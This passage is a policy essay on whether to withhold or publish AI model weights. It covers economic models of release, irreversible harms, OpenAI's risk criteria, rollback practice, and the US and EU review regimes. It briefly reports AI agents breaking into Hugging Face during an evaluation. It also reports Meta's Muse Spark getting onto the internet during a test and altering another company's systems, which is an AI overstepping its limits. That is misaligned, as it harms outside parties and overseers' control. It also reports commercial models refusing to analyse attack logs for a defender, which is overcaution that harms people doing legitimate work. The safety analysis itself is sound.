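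In both models, the decision-maker has little control over learning except through the amount of use. In practice, a government can also require tests that are more realistic than laboratory tests and less risky than a full release. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether an algorithm can go straight to the public or needs a restricted trial. After the trial, the regulator either allows the release or withdraws the algorithm. They find that a tax on harm would not work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each one believes.

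Gans also points out that a country can learn from trials elsewhere without running the risks itself. Each country may then prefer to let another go first, and together they learn too little.

### Commey: whom withholding delays

The models by Gans and by Acemoglu and Lensman assume that one decision-maker chooses for everybody. A developer that withholds its weights can delay only the people who have no other way to get the same ability. An intelligence service might steal the weights, distil the hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or download a foreign competitor's model. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software may have none of these options. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds an economic model around this difference, covering AI models that could help both attackers and defenders.

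The model describes how quickly each group finds a substitute, another model or route that does the job well enough. If the group's acquisition rate is r per year, then:

chance of having a substitute after t years = 1 − e^(−rt)

At a rate of r per year, the average wait is 1 ÷ r years. If a group has several independent routes, their rates add up. Two routes that would each take two years on average have rates of 0.5 per year, which add up to 1, so the group waits one year on average for whichever comes first.

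Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated adversaries obtain a substitute for a withheld model at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, giving average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After a year of withholding, an adversary has a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute and a defender has a 50 per cent chance. Publishing immediately raises both chances to 100 per cent, a gain of 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders.

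Commey's central result, derived from this, is that restriction gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the ability than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. If defenders are faster, they get the advantage. Commey describes the mathematics as elementary, and the result does follow almost directly from the definition of the rates. It is useful mainly because it shows that the advantage depends on which side finds substitutes faster, which people who argue for or against publishing seldom measure.

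Publishing a model can be a mistake even when adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, because its ability may be much more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them. Publishing then adds slightly more to the adversaries' expected ability after a year than to the defenders', 0.68 compared with 0.61. Publishing also gives nearly the whole ability at once to opportunistic attackers, who have few skills or resources and would hardly ever find a substitute on their own.

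Finally, the model includes a one-time irreversibility cost for losses that arise because nobody can recall copies of published weights. It counts ordinary misuse separately. Commey sets the irreversibility cost at 0.38 for weights published with safeguards and 0.52 for weights published with few restrictions. When a company controls access instead, the cost is zero in the baseline. Commey also tests cases where it is higher, since the company can still suffer a break-in or come under political pressure.

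### Four release policies

Commey compares four policies by scoring each one as its benefits minus its harm and irreversibility cost. All the baseline scores are negative, and only the differences between them matter. Commey then repeats the comparison for 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs, including the acquisition rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the size of the irreversibility cost.

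| Policy | Baseline score | Combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders get the model first, then everyone gets the weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Publish immediately with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Keep access under the developer's control | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Publish immediately with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

In the baseline, giving defenders a head start is slightly better than the alternatives. The best head start is 1.72 years, but Commey allowed at most two years, so this figure is not a recommendation. Safeguards help even though sophisticated adversaries can remove them, because some opportunistic attackers will not try or will not know how.

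A head start is only useful if defenders finish protecting their systems before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders deploy protection at rate m, adversaries find substitutes at rate a, and the head start lasts T years, then:

chance of success = m ÷ (m + a) × (1 − e^(−(m + a)T))

At the baseline rates of 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for adversaries, a six-month head start succeeds 60 per cent of the time and a head start of 1.72 years succeeds 72 per cent of the time, so most of the benefit comes in the first six months. If defenders are slow and adversaries fast, with rates of 0.5 and 4, a full year succeeds only 11 per cent of the time. Commey suggests tying the head start to results such as tested repairs and protected systems, because the time elapsed is a poor measure of either.

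The percentages in the last column show how often each policy came first among the combinations of inputs Commey chose to test. Nobody knows how likely any of those combinations is, so the percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. Keeping control was best in 7.7 per cent of cases when Commey used narrower ranges for the inputs, and in 32.3 per cent with wider ranges, almost level with publishing with safeguards at 33.4 per cent. Some wins were also tiny. A defenders' head start came first in 642 combinations, but in 118 of them the margin was below 0.01.

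The results do show which assumptions matter. Keeping control was the best policy in 25 per cent of cases where adversaries were slowest to find substitutes and 13 per cent where they were fastest. The amount of opportunistic misuse made a larger difference, moving that share from 2.5 per cent to 38 per cent, and so did the assumed benefits of openness. Two people who agree about how fast a foreign government could get a similar model might still disagree about publishing, because one worries more about amateur criminals or expects less good to come from open weights.

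### How far open models trail closed ones

A model that someone else has already published is one of the easiest substitutes to get. Commey reports a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in the institute's evaluations between January and September 2025.

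That is much shorter than the roughly one year that Commey's baseline assumes for sophisticated adversaries. If they needed five and a half months on average, the middle of the institute's range, their acquisition rate would be about 2.2 per year. Even an unlimited head start would then succeed only 53 per cent of the time at the baseline rate of deployment.

The gap between release dates is still an imperfect measure of how long anyone has to wait. The estimate covers only hacking and is based partly on a handful of simulated networks. Many defenders also lack the hardware to run a large model; Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. Hosted open models avoid that problem, and some are very cheap. The institute estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Users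 of a weaker, cheaper model can sometimes make up the difference by running many more attempts.

Commey's model also does not fit this kind of substitute very well, because it assumes that each group finds its substitute independently. When a company publishes a strong AI model, attackers and defenders can both download it the same day. That narrows any lead that withholding gives to either group, and who benefits first then depends on differences in hardware, skill and permission.

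After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company wanted to use AI to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruding agents. It first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. It finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, so it also avoided sending sensitive records to another company. Restrictions clearly hindered a defender in this case, but one incident does not show how often this happens or how many attackers the same refusals stop.

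Hugging Face recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders prepare a model of their own for such emergencies. Commey suggests that a developer could also give identified emergency teams temporary access with fewer restrictions and record everything they do. That would help defenders without publishing anything, provided the developer can verify their identities quickly enough.

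Withholding another model does not stop an adversary who already has an adequate substitute. The developer may still want to keep the weights private to prevent opportunistic misuse or permanent losses, but it has to weigh those reasons against the help that defenders would go without. Anthropic argued similarly about Fable 5, saying that weaker models could find the same software flaws.

### Losses that no later period can absorb

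All of these models add up expected gains and losses, so a large enough benefit can make up for any harm. In the version of Gans's example where people can stop, the worst outcome of full use is a net loss of 4 in the first period, which a few good periods would make up for. But no later period could make up for an AI-assisted pandemic that killed most people, and there might be nobody left to use what was learned from it.

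Adding such a loss to the example can reverse the decision. With a 10 per cent chance that AI is harmful, full use is worth 1.31 when people can stop. Suppose that harmful AI also has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in the first period, before anyone can react. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.01, or one thousandth, of the size of the catastrophe, so full use is worse than never using AI if the catastrophe is more than 1,310 times as large as one period's benefit. Raising the estimate of that ratio from 1,000 to 2,000 would therefore change the decision from going ahead to refusing, but nobody can estimate the size of the catastrophe or the 1 per cent chance that precisely.

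Treating the loss from a catastrophe as infinite does not solve the problem, because any chance of catastrophe above zero would then rule out using AI. It would also rule out waiting if waiting carried some small chance of a different catastrophe, such as a pandemic that AI could have helped to stop.

Learning by use also helps least with this kind of harm, because the first clear evidence may be the catastrophe itself. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which society usually gets a chance to respond to. Even so, several of this year's incidents went on for days or weeks before anyone responded. The two-period models leave out that delay, because in them people can stop as soon as the second period begins.

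Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that they leave out risk aversion, the preference for a certain outcome over a gamble with the same average. They cite the economist Charles Jones, who found that the case for using a technology that might cause extinction depends heavily on risk aversion, and also on whether well-being has an upper limit. If being ten times richer would make people only slightly better off, faster growth does little to justify a risk of extinction.

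Commey includes permanent losses but takes the value of a catastrophe as given. In the baseline, the irreversibility cost of publishing with safeguards equals about 13 months of that policy's ordinary benefits. That may be reasonable for a model that helps with modest cyberattacks, but seems very low for one that could help start a pandemic. At the discount rate of 35 per cent a year, a loss two years away counts half as much as one today. Part of the advantage of publishing later comes from this discounting, which is hard to defend when the loss is people's lives.

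The ranking is quite sensitive to the irreversibility cost. If it were 0.73 instead of 0.38, a little over two years of ordinary benefits, keeping the model under control would rank above publishing it immediately with safeguards, with every other number unchanged.

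## Whether safety effort should concentrate on irreversible steps

Developers have limited staff, money and computing power for safety, so a security engineer guarding weights cannot also test the next chatbot update. If a developer can correct its mistakes in a hosted model but not in a published one, it seems sensible to tolerate more mistakes in the hosted model and put most of the care into the published one.

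Suppose one developer updates a hosted model 20 times, with a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault each time. It should expect about two faults, and after each one it can withdraw the update, look for the cause and make later updates safer. Another developer publishes the weights of 20 models, each with a 2 per cent chance of having a dangerous ability that the tests missed. The chance that at least one has such an ability is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33 per cent. This developer can also learn from its mistake, but the lesson helps only with models it has not yet published.

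An irreversible release can also lower standards elsewhere. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its own safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also still protect its model better than the other developer does. The reason for relaxing safeguards disappears if the other developer hosts its model and later withdraws it, but is permanent if that developer has published the weights.

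### OpenAI's criterion

The April 2025 version of the framework is the clearest example of a developer taking irreversibility into account. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, sets out five criteria for choosing the risks that the company tracks most closely and prepares for in advance. A risk has to meet all five:

- plausible: OpenAI can describe how the ability would lead to severe harm;
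- measurable: tests can follow how close a model is to having the ability;
- severe: the harm could reach the scale of death or damage that the framework is meant for;
- net new: nobody could have done the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure would prevent it from following.

OpenAI says it based the criteria partly on a framework from Meta, a company known for publishing its weights.

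The word "or" in the last criterion makes a large difference. The table gives an illustration of each combination.

| | People could repair the harm | Nobody could repair the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Felt immediately | Included: a cyberattack that cuts off a region's power for a week | Included: a nerve gas attack on a crowded station |
| Slow to appear | Left out: a gradual loss of jobs that retraining could make up for | Included: AI research that speeds up until nobody can oversee it |

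If the criterion said "and", only the nerve gas attack would qualify. OpenAI could then ignore the power cut because engineers can restore the supply, even though patients might die in the meantime. It could also ignore runaway AI research because the harm would take time. OpenAI decided to track AI self-improvement separately partly because the risk is "potentially irremediable".

OpenAI's criterion classifies harms, while the argument for concentration is usually about steps in development, and the two often don't match. A hosted model could help someone carry out the nerve gas attack even though its developer can switch it off at any time. Publishing a weak model can't be undone, but it may harm nobody. A developer that follows the criterion will therefore also put a lot of effort into hosted models, as OpenAI does. Steps also matter under the framework, since publishing the weights of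 an existing model can require a new assessment. When OpenAI plans to publish weights, its tests are supposed to include fine-tuning the model as an attacker would.

The same revision removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems need a society-wide response. It did not say which criterion persuasion failed. It mentioned the definition of severe harm, but influence on public opinion also tends to build up slowly, and people can sometimes correct it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. The previous version had rated persuasion Critical if a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. It is hard to see how people persuaded to that degree would organise a correction.

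OpenAI has since returned to persuasion in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers harmful manipulation, influence operations and election interference. OpenAI still thinks monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before it. As long as somebody does the monitoring, that is a reasonable way to treat a harm that people can correct.

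Other developers sort risks differently. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, says its framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity. The two approaches will often lead to the same priorities, because the most severe harms include deaths, which are irreversible.

### Four objections

A developer cannot undo a mistake it has not noticed. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o within a day, but a milder form of the fault that prompted the rollback had lasted for months. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows the risk of concentrating on a few stages even more clearly. OpenAI wrote afterwards that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, which did not include the evaluation that led to the break-in. A developer that concentrated on theft and publication could likewise miss a danger elsewhere.

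Someone who favours concentration can reply that a stage without monitoring was never truly reversible, and that the developer should pay for enough monitoring to make it reversible. This is a good reply, but it greatly weakens the original argument, because monitoring is expensive and a developer that pays for it at every stage has less left to concentrate on irreversible steps. OpenAI has moved towards protecting each stage separately. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

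Irreversible decisions also rest on evidence from reversible stages, including the learning by use that Gans's model describes. A developer that neglects those stages will decide about publication with little information. It can avoid this by counting testing and hosted trials as part of the effort spent on the irreversible decision. A trial before publication then deserves much more money than an identical-looking trial of a model that will stay on the developer's servers. OpenAI's framework treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since people may later find better ways of using the model. A developer can keep measuring a hosted model and tighten its safeguards, but before publishing weights it has to leave a margin for abilities discovered later.

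In other cases, the decisive choice comes long before the irreversible step. A developer may train a model that it cannot protect from theft by a foreign government. The theft is irreversible, but by the time security staff try to prevent it, they may have no adequate option left, because some of the defences that RAND considered necessary would take far longer to build than a model takes to train.

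Someone who favors concentrating on irreversible steps can accept this and move the effort to the start of training. The developer would decide in advance how much security a model will need, and would not begin training until that security was in place. This works only if the developer can forecast the model's abilities fairly well. OpenAI's framework calls for extreme caution with models that have reached the Critical level or are forecast to reach it, and lets the company choose a checkpoint to assess during development. But assessing an early checkpoint can also mislead, because later training may add the dangerous ability.

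Finally, harm can be complete before a rollback begins. If a hosted model gives someone working instructions for a weapon, the person can save them and close the account within minutes. Withdrawing the model the next day would keep other people from getting the instructions from it, but it wouldn't stop that person from using them. The word "instantaneous" in OpenAI's criterion covers this case, so the reply is to concentrate on irreversible harm wherever it can start, including at stages where the developer could easily stop the model. For such harm, the developer needs safeguards that act before the model answers or uses a tool.

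These objections show that sorting stages into reversible and irreversible is a poor way to decide how much safety effort each one gets, because a mistake at the same stage can be minor or disastrous depending on how quickly people notice it and what the model can do in the meantime. They don't show that a developer should treat every stage alike.

### A worked comparison

Imagine a company facing two risks in the coming year. One is a faulty update to its hosted model, which has a probability of 0.5 and does 1 unit of harm a day until the company reverses it. The other is theft of the weights, which has a probability of 0.02 and causes a total loss of 1,000 units. The expected harm is:

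hosted fault = 0.5 × 1 × days until reversal

theft = 0.02 × 1,000 = 20

If the company reverses the fault in 3 days, the expected harm is 1.5 units, and theft is the larger risk by a factor of 13. If reversal takes 60 days, the expected harm is 30 units, and the hosted fault is the larger risk. The two are equal at 40 days. The theft is irreversible and the fault is reversible in every case, so the exposure time, rather than reversibility alone, determines which risk is larger.

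To decide where to spend its money, the company has to know how much risk each measure would remove and at what cost, not just the size of the risk. Suppose reversal currently takes 60 days and the company can choose among four measures, each costing 5 units of its budget. The measures come in two pairs, and the second in each pair builds on the first.

| Measure | Effect | Expected harm removed | Removed per unit spent |
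|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms and a practised rollback | 60 days become 10 | 25 | 5 |
| Faster alarms and rollback | 10 days become 3 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Tighter security for the weights | 2% chance of theft becomes 1% | 10 | 2 |
| Still tighter security | 1% becomes 0.5% | 5 | 1 |

With a budget of 5, the company should buy the alarms. With 10, it should add the tighter security, and the two together would remove 35 units of expected harm. Spending all 10 on the weights would remove only 15, and spending it all on the hosted model would remove 28.5. With 15, it should buy the second round of security before the second round of alarms. After its first purchase, the company is right to concentrate on the irreversible risk, but only because it has already made the cheap improvement elsewhere.

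Spending more on a large risk can also do less good than spending on a smaller one. Suppose the company has bought only the first set of alarms, so theft accounts for 20 units of expected harm and hosted faults for 5. If the only security measure available were a defence against foreign governments that cost 200 and halved the chance of theft, it would remove 0.05 units of expected harm per unit spent. The faster alarms would remove 0.7, or 14 times as much, even though they address the smaller risk.

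The loss from theft is the most uncertain number in the example, because nobody can estimate the damage from a stolen model to within a factor of three. If the loss were 3,000 units instead of 1,000, the first round of security would remove 30 units of expected harm, or 6 per unit spent, and would come before the alarms. A company should therefore check whether its plan would change if the loss were much larger. If the loss could include a catastrophe that ends everyone's chance to learn, adding up expected harm may be the wrong method.

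The example also assumes that a fault does the same harm every day. That is roughly true of a chatbot that flatters its users, but an agent that breaks into a power company may do nearly all its damage in the first hour. Cutting that agent's exposure time from 60 days to 10 would achieve almost nothing, and the AI company should spend the money on preventing the attack instead.

The table does not show that some measures reduce both risks. Isolating a model from the internet makes it harder for agents to attack outsiders and for a thief to send out the weights. Monitoring outgoing data can reveal either an attack or a theft. A company that gave separate teams separate budgets for reversible and irreversible risks might overlook these measures, because neither team would see the full benefit.

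### Trial and error, or no first error

Researchers who study other dangerous technologies have had a similar dispute since the 1980s. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error as a way of accepting small dangers to avoid larger ones. He argued that if people may not try anything until someone has proved it safe, they cannot learn which things are dangerous, and they lose new technologies that would have made them safer. He contrasted anticipation, which means preventing dangers in advance, with resilience, the ability to cope with harm and recover from it.

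Wildavsky accepted that prevention works well when people can predict a danger and know how to stop it. When they cannot, money spent on preventing the wrong danger leaves less for dealing with the one that arrives. Resilience depends on general resources such as wealth, knowledge and skilled people, which are useful whatever goes wrong.

In *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, also political scientists, discussed organisations that cannot work this way. Their examples included air traffic control and flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where a single error can kill hundreds of people. These organisations, which researchers call high-reliability organisations, had very few serious accidents even though their work was complex and fast. According to earlier work by the same research group, even the most junior sailor on a carrier's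 deck could stop flight operations if they saw a danger. When work became hectic, decisions passed from senior officers to whoever had the relevant skill. Staff trained constantly, checked one another's work, and were praised for reporting their own mistakes.

The two accounts agree more than their examples suggest. High-reliability organisations also learn from errors, but they work hard to learn from small ones, such as two aircraft passing slightly too close, so that they can prevent collisions. Wildavsky also wanted errors to be small. In a 1980 criticism of nuclear power, the political theorist Robert Goodin set two conditions for learning by trial and error: people must have good reason to expect that the errors will be small, and they must be able to recognise them soon. These conditions are a useful test for the stages of AI development.

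Mistakes in updates to an ordinary chatbot are often noticed quickly and easy to reverse. If an update makes the answers too long, users complain within hours and the developer restores the old version. Trial and error is probably the best method here, and months of study before each update would not be worth the delay. But the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively agreeable, also looked like an ordinary change. A developer has to ask which users an update might harm without their complaining, because complaints won't reveal that harm.

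Pretraining itself also meets the conditions, because engineers can return to a checkpoint and try something else if a run goes wrong. Guarding the checkpoints is different, because one theft can be enough to cause the harm and the developer may never recognise it. The high-reliability approach suits this task well because the threat is predictable, many of the defences are well known, and staff handle access requests every day, which gives them many chances to notice and correct small lapses such as a copy left on a laptop. Wildavsky's own rule would also favour prevention here.

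People who test dangerous agents need the same attitude. OpenAI carried on despite the early signs of trouble before the Hugging Face break-in. An aircraft carrier's crew would probably have stopped work after a warning like that until someone could explain it. OpenAI now expects a pause after its most serious alerts, which is much closer to the carrier's rule.

Publishing weights is the hardest case for both accounts. Errors may be large and slow to appear, so Goodin's conditions fail. But high reliability is also out of reach. A carrier's crew achieves it by practising the same landing thousands of times with aircraft it understands thoroughly, while a developer may publish a leading model only once or twice a year, and each one has new abilities that its makers do not fully understand. A follower of Wildavsky might even favour publication, because it gives useful tools to many people who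 could respond to unexpected trouble. That argument is strongest for models whose misuse society could survive and learn from.

The developer can get some of the practice it lacks by breaking publication into parts that it can repeat. It can remove its own safeguards and attack the model many times, host the model for small groups, and compare its predictions with the results. If several predictions turn out badly wrong, it learns that its next prediction about published weights may be wrong too. Experience has limits, and OpenAI's framework says that new kinds of severe risk may need significant safeguards even though the harm has never occurred.

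High reliability is also expensive, and competition makes it harder to sustain. An aircraft carrier can suspend landings for an hour without losing customers, but an AI developer that pauses may lose some to its rivals. Outsiders can also have trouble telling a reliable organisation from a lucky one. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the American political scientist Scott Sagan found a series of dangerous near-accidents in the control of US nuclear weapons, despite an apparently excellent record. A developer with no known loss of its weights may likewise be careful or just lucky.

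### Making steps easier to undo

A developer can spend money to make a step easier to reverse, so that later mistakes do less harm.

The simplest way is to release to fewer people at first. Suppose a service has 500 million users and gives an update to 1 per cent of them, or 5 million. If one user in 10,000 reports a fault, the developer can expect about 500 reports, which is plenty to justify withdrawing the update before it reaches the other 495 million. But if the fault seriously harms one user in 10 million, there is a 61 per cent chance that nobody in the small group will be affected. A small release also tells the developer little about harm that takes months to develop. It works best for common faults that appear quickly, and the developer has to search for rare ones deliberately.

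Developers can also practise withdrawing a model before they need to. A saved checkpoint may no longer work with newer software, or the only person who knows the procedure may be on holiday. A company could find such problems by moving a small part of its traffic back to the previous version every month. Large customers could practise too, for example by having a hospital ward work one shift without its AI tools. The exercise takes some time and causes some inconvenience, but it tests whether going back is possible.

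*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a report in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, says OpenAI can stop a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an instruction. Making this faster would hardly help, because the company's August plan allowed about an hour for raising an alert and deciding what to do. OpenAI also trains models without an internet connection, the newspaper reports, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. This change is more useful because it removes the time for a human decision in one clearly defined case. False alarms will occasionally interrupt training, but they do little harm because training can continue from a checkpoint.

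Scheduled deletion makes a training run easier to undo. A run that saves one checkpoint a day for three months leaves about 90 files. If the developer deletes each file after two weeks unless someone gives a reason to keep it, there are about 14 at any time. A thief needs only one file, and the newest is usually the most valuable, so the schedule does little to protect the current model. It mainly prevents forgotten copies of dangerous models from staying in storage for years. The developer should suspend the schedule after an incident, since investigators may need the version that misbehaved.

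Easy reversal can also make people careless. A manager who knows that a rollback takes an hour may approve an update that needed another week of testing. If that happens often, the company will have shorter but more frequent faults and may be no better off. Two possible remedies are to keep the release standard fixed when rollbacks improve and to review every rollback as a failure, even when it went smoothly.

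None of these methods makes it possible to recall published weights. The developer of an open model can only delay publishing the weights until it has learned more, or reduce the model's capabilities before publishing them. The choice between investing in reversibility and investing in prevention therefore exists mainly for hosted and internal models, where reversibility often appears to require fewer resources. A practised rollback also helps against faults that nobody predicted, which safeguards usually don't because they are designed for particular dangers.

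### How the rules divide attention

If irreversible steps deserve the most care, governments should look most closely at models whose developers plan to publish the weights, but the United States appears to have looked least closely at those models.

President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing advanced AI models in early June 2026. It asks officials to create secret tests for hacking ability, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Developers can then volunteer to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

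On 4 August, officials showed AI companies how the review would work. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the review covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It also reported that nothing in the review restricts open models after their release. During a review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit access and record who uses it.

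The exclusion may not be permanent. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the companies they were considering adding open-weight models. More than a month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still had not published the document. Outsiders therefore know about the exclusion only from people who attended or heard about private meetings, and officials may have changed the terms since. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reported that, at the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord adds checks within those companies but does not oblige anyone else to have an open model reviewed.

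The review also comes late in development. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible rather than early checkpoints (Fortune, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). A nearly finished model most accurately shows what the public will receive, but by then the developer has already faced the risks of theft and internal use that METR described. The review therefore covers the release of hosted models, which developers can reverse, but misses publication and the start of training.

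There is a case for leaving open models out of a voluntary American review. The most capable models are closed, so officials who study them see early what open models will later be able to do. Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 was 4.3 months behind on narrow hacking tests. Officials could use that time to help defenders prepare. A voluntary review would also miss the strongest open models, many of which are Chinese. Joseph Hoefer, a policy adviser quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Once governments have access to such models, they can test them without the developer's help, as British and American institutes jointly did with Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

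A review of open models would be incomplete for these reasons, but they don't justify exempting American developers from it. An early warning from a closed model is also weak evidence of whether a particular open model is safe to publish, since the two can differ in training data, safeguards and ability.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, discusses Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During a security test, the model got onto the internet because an outside testing company had made a configuration error, and it altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, weeks after making the model available to customers. It plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would exempt that version from the government's review under the reported terms. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown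 University, thinks a business decision to publish should make no difference to whether a model is reviewed. If irreversible steps deserve more safety effort, that decision should bring more scrutiny, because Meta could fix a fault in the hosted version but not in every copy of the published one.

Reviewers can test an open model with its safeguards removed and base their judgment on what it can do in that condition. This addresses the common objection that reviewing open models is pointless because anyone can strip out their safeguards. It is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can do this to closed models too, through distillation or fine-tuning. That comparison is weak because a distilled copy usually has less ability than the original, and a developer that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can stop offering it.

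To have consequences, a review also needs some way to keep dangerous models out of use. MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but would ban those that fail a safety assessment. Critics object that criminals would download banned models anyway. MacCarthy replies that most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on machines rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law. Like a takedown, such a ban would probably hinder casual users much more than a foreign government or someone with a small model on a laptop. MacCarthy accepts that companies outside American jurisdiction are the real difficulty and proposes cooperation with China on narrow, shared dangers. A review before publication avoids much of this problem for American models, because only one organisation has to be persuaded at that point.

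The EU AI Act applies to both kinds of model. It exempts open models from some paperwork, unless they are classed as posing a systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk once its training reaches 10^25 calculations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met, or will meet, this threshold, so the notification can arrive during training, well before the American review begins.

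Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a hosted model, these powers could work as quickly as the order that took Fable 5 offline. For an open model, they could stop only the developer's own distribution, so the power to restrict it is most useful in the weeks between the notification and publication.
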